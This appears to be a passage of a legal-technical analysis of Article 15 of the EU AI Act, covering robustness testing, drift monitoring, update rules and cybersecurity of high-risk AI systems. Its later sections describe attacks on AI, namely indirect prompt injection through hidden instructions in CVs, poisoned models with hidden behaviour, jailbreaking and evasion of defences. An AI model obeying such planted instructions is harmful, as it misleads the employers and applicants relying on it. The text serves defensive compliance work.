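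AESIA's own example of a formal method is unconvincing. The provider of the false-report detector counts how often certain words appear in genuine and false reports, uses these counts to build a function that classifies a control group correctly, and compares the detector with that function. This proves nothing about the detector, because the function is just a second classifier and may be wrong outside the control group. The comparison may even favour a detector that reacts to keywords, which are the danger identified in the risk analysis, because such a detector would agree with the function most often.

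### What 300 tests without a failure prove

Suppose the provider improves the detector, alters 300 new, randomly chosen reports and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The provider can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no test fails, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so a claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

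The result covers only the kind of change the provider tested, in this case random changes to 5% of the words. It doesn't cover typos, reports that officers have dictated, or an attacker who deliberately searches for the ten most damaging words to change.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 tests are independent. Thirty versions of each of ten reports are not independent tests, because versions of the same report tend to succeed or fail together. The reports also have to resemble those the police will receive. If all 300 came from Madrid, the 1% limit would not apply to reports from a village in Galicia.

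The ISO/IEC draft also suggests looking at how uncertain a model is, and treats consistently high confidence as a sign of robustness. Such confidence is weak evidence by itself, because a model can be confident and wrong.

### From the model to the whole system

Researchers mostly test models, while Article 15 applies to systems. Nolte and colleagues, as described above, would assess each component and then combine the results. Suppose the X-ray product has three components in series: software that imports the image, the neural network, and software that alerts the radiologist. Each works correctly in 99% of cases, and the product works only if all three do. If their failures are independent, the product works in

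0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

or about 97% of cases. The product fails three times as often as any one component.

Failures are often not independent, because the components face the same conditions. A very dark image may cause both the import software and the network to fail. Such shared failures do no extra harm when the components run in series. If all three always failed on the same images, the product would work in 99% of cases instead of 97%.

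Shared causes are much more dangerous when one component is supposed to back up another. If two networks each miss 7 in 100 cases of pneumonia and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same case only about 0.5 times in 100. In the earlier cost example, adding a second network reduced missed cases only from 7 to 6.8. A vendor should expect a similarly small improvement if both networks learned from similar images and tend to miss the same cases.

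An even bigger problem is that the 99% figure may not hold once the components work together. The vendor measured the network on clean images, but in the product it receives images from the import software. If that software rounds the grey levels slightly, it still passes its own test, but the network might interpret only 94% of the rounded images correctly. The product would then work in about 92% of cases, and nobody could tell why from the separate test reports.

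A test of the whole system can find such problems. The vendor feeds in original files from the hospital's machines and checks what appears on the radiologist's screen. AESIA advises testing on hardware with the same capacity as in real use. The ISO/IEC draft also expects an assessment if the final hardware calculates with lower numerical precision, since this can change a network's outputs.

Buscemi and colleagues list further checks, such as exposing the system to extreme loads and breaking parts of it in a realistic environment. They classify backup components and the handover to a human as "controls", which an assessor verifies by confirming that they exist. That is not enough for Article 15(4), because an untested backup may not work. The X-ray vendor should switch off the server that runs the network and see whether the radiologist notices that the software has stopped reading images.

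The vendor also needs to measure how well the handover works. Suppose the X-ray product contains a detector that recognises 95% of portable images and leaves them to the radiologist. The network reads the other 5% and misses 15 in 100 cases of pneumonia among them. Then, without any warning, the software misses about 0.75 in every 100 pneumonia cases on portable machines, provided the images the detector fails to recognise are no harder to read than the rest. The vendor must also count how many ordinary images the detector sends to the radiologist by mistake, because staff may start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

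AESIA's promotion system has a safeguard that the provider could test in a similar way. Some employees have incomplete records, which could put them at a disadvantage. The system therefore alerts staff to these employees and produces an alternative ranking based on estimates of the missing information. To test this, the provider could delete parts of complete records, check whether the alert appears, and compare each employee's rank in the alternative ranking with their rank based on the complete record.

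When a whole-system test fails, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reproducing the failure to find out which components cause it, and stating which interactions nobody could test. This often matters for products that use another company's language model. The maker of the CV-screening tool can test how its product behaves when the model responds slowly, returns nothing or changes its format. But it may be unable to find out why the model itself handles certain CVs badly, and its conclusions should reflect that limit.

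### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether robustness conflicts with accuracy. Among the papers that Nolte and colleagues cite, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), Zhang and colleagues (2019) and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found a conflict, while Yang and colleagues (2020) and Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) thought that a model could achieve both. All five papers concern deliberate attacks and are four to seven years old, so they are little help in predicting how well a current product will work with a new X-ray machine.

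Suppose, as a simplified example, that a classifier can rely either on one clear sign of disease, which is right 90% of the time and hard to disguise, or on hundreds of faint patterns, which together are right 98% of the time but which tiny alterations can reverse. Relying on the faint patterns makes the classifier more accurate on ordinary images but useless under attack. If the data contained a clear sign that was right 98% of the time, accuracy and robustness would not conflict. Whether they conflict may therefore depend on the data, and both camps may be right about different data.

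The conflict between robustness and accuracy is easier to avoid with accidental changes. Tamponi and colleagues report that large and diverse datasets make systems more robust to variation and noise. The same data may also improve ordinary accuracy, but a provider has to measure whether it does.

Recent work treats the trade-off as something to check for each system. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to identify which other properties a robustness measure could affect, including accuracy, fairness, privacy and cost, and to compare them before and after the measure is applied. Point 2(b) of Annex IV to the Act also requires the technical documentation to include decisions about trade-offs between the requirements. Nolte and colleagues do not expect standards to prescribe a particular balance, so providers will have to justify their own.

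Suppose the X-ray vendor has two versions of its classifier:

| Version | Accuracy on sharp images | Accuracy on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% |
| B | 93% | 90% |

If q is the share of blurred images, A's overall accuracy is (95 − 15q)% and B's is (93 − 3q)%. The two are equal when q is one sixth, or about 17%. A hospital with 5% blurred images would get more correct answers from A, and one with 30% would get more from B.

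The vendor should not decide on the average alone. Blurred images may come mainly from patients who are too ill to keep still, and a missed pneumonia could harm them most. The vendor would then have a good reason to choose B even for the first hospital. It might also use A for sharp images and B for blurred ones, though it would then have to test the software that tells them apart.

### How to recognise an inadequate test report

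Owotogbe and colleagues list 44 requirements for robustness audits. They derived 43 of them from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate these. 81% of the ratings were favourable, but at least four in five respondents had no more than three years' experience of assessing robustness, which weakens that support. The researchers have not yet evaluated the list in real audits. An assessor can still use it as a checklist to spot what a report leaves out.

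Imagine that the provider of the false-report detector submits a short report. It altered 5% of the words in a set of police reports and ran 10,000 tests. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point, within the tolerance, and the provider concludes that the detector is robust. An assessor should respond to each statement with questions:

| Statement | Questions for the provider |
|---|---|
| "The detector is robust." | Against which changes, and for which uses? What did you leave out, and why? |
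| "We ran 10,000 tests." | How many original reports did you use, and where did they come from? |
| "Accuracy fell by half a point." | How many labels changed, in which direction, and for which groups of people? |
| "The drop was within the tolerance." | When did you set the tolerance, and how did you justify it? |
| "We tested the detector." | Did you test the finished product on the hardware that the police use, or only the model? |

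The number of original reports is especially important because a provider that makes 200 versions of each of 50 reports has still only tested how the detector handles 50 complaints. If the provider shortened the tests to save time or computing costs, it should limit its conclusion to what it tested.

A list of safeguards also cannot replace test results, because it only describes what the provider tried. If the provider writes that it trained the detector on altered reports, the assessor still needs results from before and after that training, on reports that were not used in it.

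The assessor should also look more closely at a report that lists no failures. Developers normally find some weaknesses, and the records of earlier experiments should show them. If those records begin with the successful test, the assessor should ask what happened before it.

The most direct check is to repeat part of the work. The assessor chooses 50 fresh reports, alters them as the provider describes and runs them through the product. This requires no access to the model's internals. Fifty tests are too few to confirm a low failure rate, but they can expose a false claim. For example, if the true rate were 1%, five or more failures would occur in fewer than 1 in 500 such checks. If the description is too vague for the assessor to repeat the test, the provider's report is inadequate for that reason alone.

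The assessor should also compare version numbers. If the police are buying version 3.4 and the report covers version 3.1, the provider has to show that the changes in between could not have affected the results, or run the tests again.

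## Keeping performance consistent after release

A test report describes one version of a system before its release, but Article 15(1) also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle".

### When the lifecycle starts and ends

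Article 12(1) uses "lifetime" rather than "lifecycle" for the period over which high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the words may be synonyms, or that "lifetime" may mean the period in which people use the system, while "lifecycle" runs from the first design to decommissioning.

The wider reading causes a problem at the start of the lifecycle. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows that Article 2(8) still exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A provider therefore breaks no rule if its prototype misreads half its images in the laboratory. Nolte and colleagues suggest that "lifecycle" may instead tell providers to consider Article 15 while they design the system. Article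 15 already opens by requiring providers to design and develop systems to meet its requirements, so the choice of reading matters little before release.

The end of the lifecycle matters more. If the X-ray vendor stops supporting its classifier in 2034 but some hospitals use it until 2038, both readings cover those four years, even though the vendor no longer repairs the product. Article 13(3)(e) partly solves this by requiring the instructions to state the system's expected lifetime and necessary maintenance. A vendor that states a lifetime of six years warns the hospital in time and can argue that later use falls outside the intended purpose.

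### Two classifiers with the same average

Machine-learning researchers often use the variance of a metric to measure how much performance changes over time. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could count as consistent performance. For monthly accuracy figures, the variance is the average squared difference between each month's figure and the yearly average.

Suppose one X-ray classifier, A, alternates between 91% and 93% accuracy, and another, B, starts at 97.5% and loses one percentage point every month. For comparison, the table adds C, which has B's monthly figures in reverse order, and D, whose accuracy never changes.

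| Classifier | First month | Last month | Yearly average | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 93% | 92% | 1 |
| B | 97.5% | 86.5% | 92% | 11.9 |
| C | 86.5% | 97.5% | 92% | 11.9 |
| D | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

D would rank best on variance alone, and B, which is getting worse, would rank the same as C, which is improving. A sensible test therefore starts by checking whether accuracy is high enough. If 90% is the appropriate accuracy for this use, A complies all year and B stops complying in the ninth month. C should not have been on the market for its first four months, and D should not have been on the market at all.

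The word "consistently" matters most if the appropriate level is lower, say 85%. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance in addition to an appropriate level, so the better view is that a vendor who neither explains nor stops a steady decline breaches the duty before accuracy falls to the minimum. B's vendor could argue that accuracy was high enough every month, but B will fall below 85% in month 14 if nothing changes.

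Some variation is pure chance. If a hospital checks 400 images a month and the classifier's true accuracy is always 92%, the expected variance of the monthly figures is

0.92 × 0.08 / 400 = 0.000184, or about 1.8 squared percentage points

A's variance is lower than chance alone would produce, so its variation is no evidence of real change. With 10,000 images a month, chance would produce a variance of only about 0.07. A standard with one fixed limit on variance would therefore penalise products used in small hospitals, which process fewer images. Nolte and colleagues also consider some variation unavoidable, and want standards and guidelines to explain how to measure consistency and how much of it a provider needs.

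### Backups and safe stops

The redundancy measures suggested in Article 15(4) include backups, which keep the service running when a part breaks, and fail-safe plans, which put the system into a safe state. Under Recital 75, the triggers for safely interrupting a system are certain anomalies and operation outside predetermined boundaries.

The provider has to define both triggers in advance. For the X-ray product, an anomaly could be 50 answers of "no pneumonia" in a row. If a fifth of patients have pneumonia, this would happen by chance in only about one in 70,000 runs of 50 images. A boundary could be a list of supported X-ray machines, so that the software refuses images from any other model.

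Interrupting a system safely can mean more than switching it off. A CV-screening tool can stop and leave the applications to the recruiters, but a forklift whose emergency brake has stopped working should also warn the driver and perhaps limit its speed. AESIA recommends that the system first alert the people responsible and shut itself down if nobody reacts within a safe period. That period could be a day for the CV tool but less than a second for the forklift.

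Fallbacks can fail too. In AESIA's example of the false-report detector, the provider runs the system in several data centres so that police stations can always use it, even if one centre loses power. This doesn't prevent wrong answers, because every centre runs the same model and a misleading phrase will cause the same error in every copy.

AESIA's promotion system alerts staff to employees about whom it holds less information than average, so it can miss a fault that affects everyone. If a broken connection wipes out last year's appraisals for the whole company, the average falls as well, and the alert lists the same people as before. A fixed minimum amount of information per employee would catch the fault. The alternative ranking fills gaps using data on employees with complete records, so someone whose missing appraisals were excellent may receive an ordinary estimate and lose the promotion.

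The 2019 ethics guidelines suggest, as a fallback, switching from a statistical model to fixed rules or to a human. Both options need maintenance. A lender's fallback rules may have been written when incomes and interest rates were different, and they must also meet Article 15 because they are part of the high-risk system. A human fallback needs enough staff. If the software reads 300 X-rays a day and the radiologists have time for only 100, the backlog grows by 200 each day the software is out of service.

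### When a system chooses its own training data

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any that arise.

Lending shows how a loop works. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. Suppose a credit model updates itself every month from repayment records. It starts with 50 occupations and 10 past borrowers in each. The true default rate is 5% everywhere, but the model refuses applicants from any occupation in which two or more of the ten defaulted. The chance of this happening to a given occupation is

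1 − 0.95^10 − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 8.6%

So the model will probably shut out about four of the 50 occupations through bad luck. Their members get no more loans, so no new records arrive to correct the error. But if the model underestimates the risk of lending to an occupation, new defaults will soon correct it. The loop therefore preserves only the errors that hurt applicants. The lender's accuracy figures don't reveal these errors either, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

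One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If 100 people from one of these occupations receive loans, about 95 will repay and the model can correct its estimate. The other five will have debts they can't pay, so the loans should be small.

AESIA's detector of false police reports has a feedback loop that the agency's guide does not address. Officers record the correct answer when they notice a mistake, and the provider uses these corrections in later training. But if the system marks a genuine report as false and the police drop the case, they may never learn that it was genuine. The new training data will then contain few examples of the error that the provider most wants to avoid. The provider could have officers investigate a random sample of the reports marked as false.

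The provider retrains the detector from time to time, but the detector does not learn continuously. AESIA still recommends applying the measures for continuous learning to systems that providers retrain through updates. This goes slightly beyond the most natural reading of "continue to learn", but it makes sense because a feedback loop causes the same error whether the system updates once a year or every night.

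### Loops in fixed models

Article 15(4) does not mention feedback loops in models that never change after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15(1) still covers these loops. A fixed model's outputs can change the environment its later inputs come from. Since the model doesn't adapt, its accuracy may fall, and Article 15(1) requires appropriate accuracy throughout the system's lifecycle.

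The rule on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning after release. Even if the legislators chose that limit deliberately, it exempts fixed models only from the stricter duty to reduce the risk "as far as possible". It gives no reason to exempt them from the general duty on accuracy.

However, this argument doesn't cover feedback loops that make a model more accurate. Suppose a credit model that doesn't learn after release refuses people who could have repaid. They borrow from more expensive lenders, fall into debt and become bad risks, so a year later the model's prediction about them is correct. Article 15(1) is little help here, and the provider has to deal with the harm through risk management under Article 9. Whether or not the system keeps learning, Article 10(2)(f) also requires providers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence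 future inputs.

In 2026 the European Union made it easier for deployers to look for such effects. Under the new Article 4a(2), they may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful biases. The provision mentions feedback loops but does not require deployers to look for them.

### Detecting drift

Performance can also decline without any loop, through distribution shift over time, usually called *drift*. AESIA distinguishes two main forms. In data drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In model drift, also called concept drift, the same input requires a different answer, so P(Y|X) changes. For example, if interest rates rise, an applicant with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers becomes more likely to default.

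The high-risk requirements do not name drift. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and finds that 27 mainly address risks specific to AI. Feedback loops are among these risks, but distribution shift is not explicitly listed. The paper notes that its list is only a minimum, because Article 9 requires providers to deal with all known and foreseeable risks. Drift is certainly foreseeable, so Article 9 covers it.

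Data drift is easier to detect because the provider only has to compare new inputs with old ones. Concept drift shows up only when the correct answers arrive, which for a loan may take years. AESIA recommends estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence in the meantime. If a model is 95% sure of 600 decisions and 70% sure of another 400, the estimated accuracy is

(600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 85%

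This method works only while the confidence figures remain trustworthy. If interest rates rise and the model's accuracy falls to 75%, the inputs may look the same, in which case the estimate will stay at 85%. A provider should therefore use the method as an early warning for data drift and still collect correct answers as soon as it can.

### The monitoring plan

*Article 72* requires providers to set up a post-market monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs, so waiting for complaints is not enough. According to Recital 155 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. AESIA rightly expects the behaviour of systems that do not keep learning to vary over time too.

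The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Act originally provided for a binding template, but the European Union dropped it in 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The Commission also plans guidelines on post-market monitoring and on substantial modification, according to a list on IPEX, a website through which the EU's parliaments exchange documents.

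Until then, a provider has to decide for itself what to put in the plan. The plan should at least name the metrics, the source of the correct answers, the number of cases, the alarm level and the person who must act. The number of cases is easy to underestimate. Suppose the X-ray vendor has radiologists check a random sample each month, and raises an alarm if accuracy is more than two standard errors below the usual 95%. If true accuracy falls to 90%, a sample of 400 images has about a 97% chance of triggering the alarm in the first month, compared with 38% for a sample of 50.

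The vendor also needs separate figures for each hospital. If 20 hospitals read equal numbers of images and accuracy at one drops from 95% to 75%, the overall average falls by just one point.

It is unclear when Article 72 starts to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a policy database, gives 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I. This matches the wording of the amendment, which postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, and the monitoring is meant to check requirements that do not apply yet, so the duty can have little if any practical effect before those sections apply. A provider that starts monitoring early will at least have a baseline of normal performance.

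### What deployers have to do

Providers depend on deployers for much of this data. Under Article 26, deployers must use the system and monitor its operation according to its instructions, and inform the provider where relevant. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and report the risk. They must also report serious incidents.

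How well the duty to monitor works depends on the quality of the instructions. AESIA wants deployers to watch accuracy figures and changes in the data, but Article 26 does not require a hospital to work out how to measure drift. If the vendor wants radiologists to check 400 images a month, it should state this in the instructions and agree with the hospital in the contract who pays them.

Deployers must also keep any automatically recorded logs they control for a period suited to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for the CV-screening tool, because an employer may need a year to find out whether a new recruit is good at the job. If the employer has deleted the logs by then, nobody can compare the tool's score with the recruit's performance. Data protection law limits how long the employer may keep such records, so the provider should specify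 the few items it needs the employer to keep, such as the score and the software version.

### When an update requires a new assessment

Providers usually correct drift by retraining the system, but retraining changes a product that has already passed its conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the same paragraph exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

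Article 43(4) mentions only learning systems, but the general definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. The X-ray vendor can therefore plan to retrain a fixed model too. A sentence like "we will update the network when necessary" would probably not be enough, because Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the system will remain compliant. The vendor could commit to retraining the same type of network every quarter on images from the supported machines, and to releasing the new version only if it misses at most 8 in 100 cases of pneumonia on a test set never used for training.

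With that plan in place, the rules would probably work out as follows:

| Event | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | No |
| It retrains the network as planned, and the new version misses 6 in 100 cases | No |
| It releases a retrained version that misses 11 in 100 | Yes, because the change is outside the plan and affects compliance |
| It starts to offer the product for children, whom the first assessment did not cover | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
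| It switches to a new type of network that the plan does not mention | Yes, if this affects compliance, which is likely |
| A hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the software stays the same | No, because the AI system has not changed |

In the last case, no new assessment is due when the hospital changes its machine, even if accuracy collapses. But the vendor may need one if it then retrains the network to repair the damage without having planned to. This could tempt a vendor to leave a declining product alone, although Article 20 requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that no longer complies. A vendor with a good plan for changes can make the repair much sooner.

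The text is also unclear on whether an unplanned improvement "affects" compliance. In ordinary language it may, but requiring a new assessment for every improvement would discourage vendors from making any. The more sensible reading covers only changes that could make the system less compliant. Under either reading, the vendor has to test the new version, since a network that makes fewer mistakes overall may make more for one group of patients.

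Small losses in accuracy can add up over many updates. Suppose each of 12 updates adds 0.3 missed cases per 100, and the vendor compares each version only with the one before. No single update looks important, but missed cases rise from 5 to 8.6 per 100, above the limit of 8. The vendor should therefore compare every new version with the one that went through the conformity assessment.

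## Protecting a high-risk system against deliberate attack

Article 15(5) covers people who deliberately exploit a system's vulnerabilities without authorisation, as opposed to unintended harm from drift or careless updates. It requires protection that suits the circumstances and the risks, and ends with a list of threats specific to AI. The 2026 amendment did not change this wording, but it added a provision on how to prove compliance.

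### Who attacks, and how much protection a system needs

Recital 76 describes the attackers as "malicious third parties". *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on AI cybersecurity that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released in May 2026, also uses "malicious" in its definition. Article 15(5), which is binding, requires only that the third party is unauthorised. Suppose a student uploads strange files to the CV-screening tool out of curiosity and finds one that makes it give every later applicant a score of zero. Article 15(5) covers this case because the student had no permission, even though they meant no harm.

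AESIA's cybersecurity guide (2025) counts legitimate users who misuse a system and insiders with access they should not have as possible attackers. This supports the broader reading of "third parties", under which paragraph 5 covers a recruiter who jailbreaks the CV tool. But the guide is not binding, and it does not explain how an employer's own staff can be third parties.

The right level of protection depends on who can reach the system and what they could gain. Only hospital staff can normally send images to the X-ray classifier, and few of them would benefit from a wrong diagnosis. The CV tool accepts files from strangers who all want a high score, so its provider needs much stronger checks on incoming files.

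*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a Joint Research Centre analysis of the Commission's original proposal, concluded that a system can comply even if nobody knows how to secure its model fully, as long as measures outside the model reduce the risks effectively.

A limit on the number of attempts is a simple example. Suppose each manipulated file has a 0.1% chance of fooling a model, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who can try 1,000 times succeeds at least once with a probability of

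1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If the system blocks an account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 2%, although the model itself is no stronger. The benefit disappears if the attacker can open 50 accounts or practise on a copy of the model.

### The threats on the list

Article 15(5) names five kinds of problem:

| Threat | What it affects | Example | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|
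| Data poisoning | The training data | An employee changes the labels on photos so that an attendance system confuses two colleagues | Limits on who can edit data, a record of every change, searches for unusual data |
| Model poisoning | The model or a ready-made part of it | A company builds its product on a downloaded model that contains hidden behaviour | Trusted suppliers, checks that files are unaltered, tests for hidden behaviour |
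| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | The input | A pattern on a T-shirt makes the attendance camera mistake the wearer for someone else | Training on manipulated inputs, filters, a second check by a person |
| Confidentiality attacks | The secrecy of the data or the model | Someone works out from a system's answers whether a particular person was in its training data | Fewer queries per user, less detailed outputs, privacy techniques during training |
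| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model itself | A classifier relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs | Design reviews, tests, repair of the model |

The attendance system comes from AESIA, which also uses a system that decides on applications for public aid.

The Act requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control" these threats. The provider of the attendance system could prevent poisoning by letting only two people edit labels, and detect it by comparing new labels with old ones. It could respond to an alarm by stopping the next update, and resolve the problem by restoring the correct labels and retraining. "Control" is harder to distinguish from the other four. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines it as limiting or containing the consequences over time, so requiring a badge as well as a face would qualify.

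The draft's definitions do not always match the Act. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a finished system looks up in use, whereas the Act mentions only the training data set. The draft also describes an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but the Act covers any input designed to make the model err. A hidden instruction in a CV, which may be several sentences long, is classed separately in the draft as "indirect prompt injection", meaning instructions that an attacker places in material the system will process later. A provider should test for such instructions whichever label applies.

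Some well-known defences no longer work well. To counter evasion, AESIA recommends defensive distillation, which trains one network on the confidence scores of another. But Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that stronger attacks defeat it. A provider that relied mainly on this technique would struggle to show that it had followed the generally acknowledged state of the art, as Article 8 requires.

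### How much privacy does a defence provide?

Confidentiality attacks show why the name of a defence is not enough. The provider of AESIA's public aid system trained it on ten years of anonymised decisions. It still sees a risk that an attacker could work out whose data it used, and chooses differential privacy as a defence. This technique adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the result much. Its strength depends on a number, ε (epsilon):

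P(result, with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result, without it)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person's data was in the training set. After seeing the result, the attacker can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure:

| ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |

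With an ε of 3, the attacker could become almost certain, yet the provider could truthfully write in its documentation that it uses differential privacy. AESIA's example gives no value for ε. It also describes adding noisy copies of the data to the training set, which does not by itself provide differential privacy, particularly if the originals stay in the set. An assessor should ask what ε is and how the provider calculated it. A smaller ε usually means more noise and less accuracy, so the provider has to weigh this defence against its duty of accuracy under Article 15(1).

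### Which vulnerabilities are specific to AI

The list of threats applies to "AI specific vulnerabilities", a term the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when a component without AI replaced the model.

The test works well for simple cases. A thief with a stolen password could still log in to the CV tool if fixed rules replaced the language model, so that weakness is an ordinary one. A hidden instruction to award full marks would have no effect on fixed rules, so vulnerability to it is specific to AI.

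However, the result can depend on which conventional program replaces the language model. Suppose an applicant copies 50 keywords from the job advertisement into their application in white text. This trick would work as easily on a program that counts keywords as on the language model, but it would not work on a program that considers only exam grades. The fairest comparison is with a conventional program that does the same job and is built the way most developers would build it.

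The replacement test also conflicts in some cases with the Act's list of AI-specific problems in Article 15(5). A competitor who sees enough scores from a credit model may be able to copy it, but the same is true of a simple points formula. Copying would therefore count as an ordinary weakness under the test, even though the list includes confidentiality attacks. The test is more useful for threats not on the list, such as inputs that overload a system by forcing it into unusually long calculations.

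Providers must address both AI-specific and ordinary weaknesses, because the general duty of resilience covers all "system vulnerabilities". The distinction mainly determines whether the five listed measures, from "prevent" to "control", apply and which standard is relevant. The CEN-CENELEC draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity and leaves passwords, servers and networks to other standards. A provider that followed the draft but kept an easily guessed administrator password would still breach Article 15(5).

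### Three readings of "model flaws"

"Model flaws" is the least clear item on the list because the other items are attacks, and a model can have flaws without being attacked. Nolte and colleagues would include only flaws that let someone exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities.

The definition in the CEN-CENELEC draft is broader in that it covers weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, including those that affect reliability as well as security. But it is also narrower, because it refers to a weakness "that is exploited", which would exclude a flaw until an attacker uses it. A note below the definition contradicts this by stating that model flaws exist independently of external attacks. The note is more sensible, because a provider cannot prevent a problem that only counts as a problem after the attack.

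AESIA's reading is the broadest because it also includes defects in how a provider connects the model to other software. In the public aid example, local authorities install the system on their own servers, where different software versions could cause errors. The provider therefore packages the system with all its components so that every authority runs the same versions. This is good practice, but a version mismatch is hardly a flaw in the model. The guide itself places these defects on the border between AI security and ordinary IT security.

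The narrow reading is probably the best one, because Article 15(5) protects against people who exploit vulnerabilities, and the rest of the article already covers a model that is merely inaccurate. In the X-ray example, the classifier's reliance on the stamp is a problem of accuracy and robustness. It is also a model flaw in the sense of paragraph 5 only if an outsider can add stamps to images.

A provider can follow AESIA's advice and list the known weaknesses of the type of model it uses, with a measure for each. It should then check whether an outsider could trigger each weakness.

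### What the provider may choose

Providers must take measures against the listed threats only "where appropriate", but they have to be able to defend their choice. A company that collects all its own data and lets only three employees handle it may need less protection against data poisoning than one that gathers text from the internet. It still has to consider the risk, since one of those employees could deliberately poison the data.

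The list is also not exhaustive, because the Act introduces it with "shall include". AESIA adds attacks through suppliers, attacks that overload the system, and attacks that draw information from physical signals such as power consumption, and it warns providers not to treat its own catalogue of threats as complete either.

The CEN-CENELEC draft lets a provider use an alternative where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided the technical documentation justifies this. This exception is reasonable for techniques that do not yet exist for a type of model, but it should not become a general excuse for avoiding techniques because they are expensive.

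Nolte and colleagues point out that paragraph 5, unlike paragraph 4, mentions technical solutions but not organisational measures. It would make little sense to infer that the legislators wanted organisational measures only for robustness. Technical access controls don't keep out former employees whose accounts stay active, and the opening sentence of paragraph 5 requires a resilient system however the provider achieves it. Recital 76 also refers to suitable measures without limiting them to technical ones.

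AESIA expects organisational measures too. Providers should list everything an attacker could target, such as data, models and software libraries, and record who may do what with each item. Staff should have only the access they need and lose it when they leave. In the public aid example, the provider is a small company whose employees each have several roles, so it records access rights in an ordinary office program. Contracts with outside developers should require security audits and set deadlines for fixing serious vulnerabilities.

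The draft standard covers "organizational and technical solutions", but its recommended organisational controls are in an annex that is only informative. A provider could therefore follow the standard without adopting all of them. Leaving any out without another plan for the same risks would be unwise.

### Why no system can be completely secure

Nolte and colleagues conclude that Article 15(5) cannot require complete protection. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and solutions appropriate to the risks, and Article 9(5) allows some residual risk. An absolute duty would also be impossible to meet, because nobody can test every input, attackers invent new methods after a product's release, and a defence against one attack may not work against another. The CEN-CENELEC draft likewise states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

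But the Joint Research Centre warned in 2023 that compliance might not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. The Act has no exception for them, so a provider that cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level must not market the system. Often, the provider can change the product instead. For example, if nobody can stop a language model from following instructions hidden in applications for public aid, the provider can remove the model's ability to approve payments and let it only sort the files.

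Where some risk remains, the provider has to record it. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the cybersecurity measures, and Article 9 requires a documented assessment of the remaining risk. An entry for the CV tool might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Applicants hide instructions to the language model in their CVs |
| Measures | The software removes text that a human reader could not see, and flags the CV |
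| Test | 500 manipulated CVs, written by testers who knew how the filter worked |
| Result | 4 of them still raised the applicant's score |
| Remaining risk | About 2 successful attempts a year, if 200 applicants try |
| Why the provider accepts it | A recruiter reads every CV before inviting anyone |
| When to reassess | A new language model, a published way around the filter, or a sudden rise in flagged CVs |

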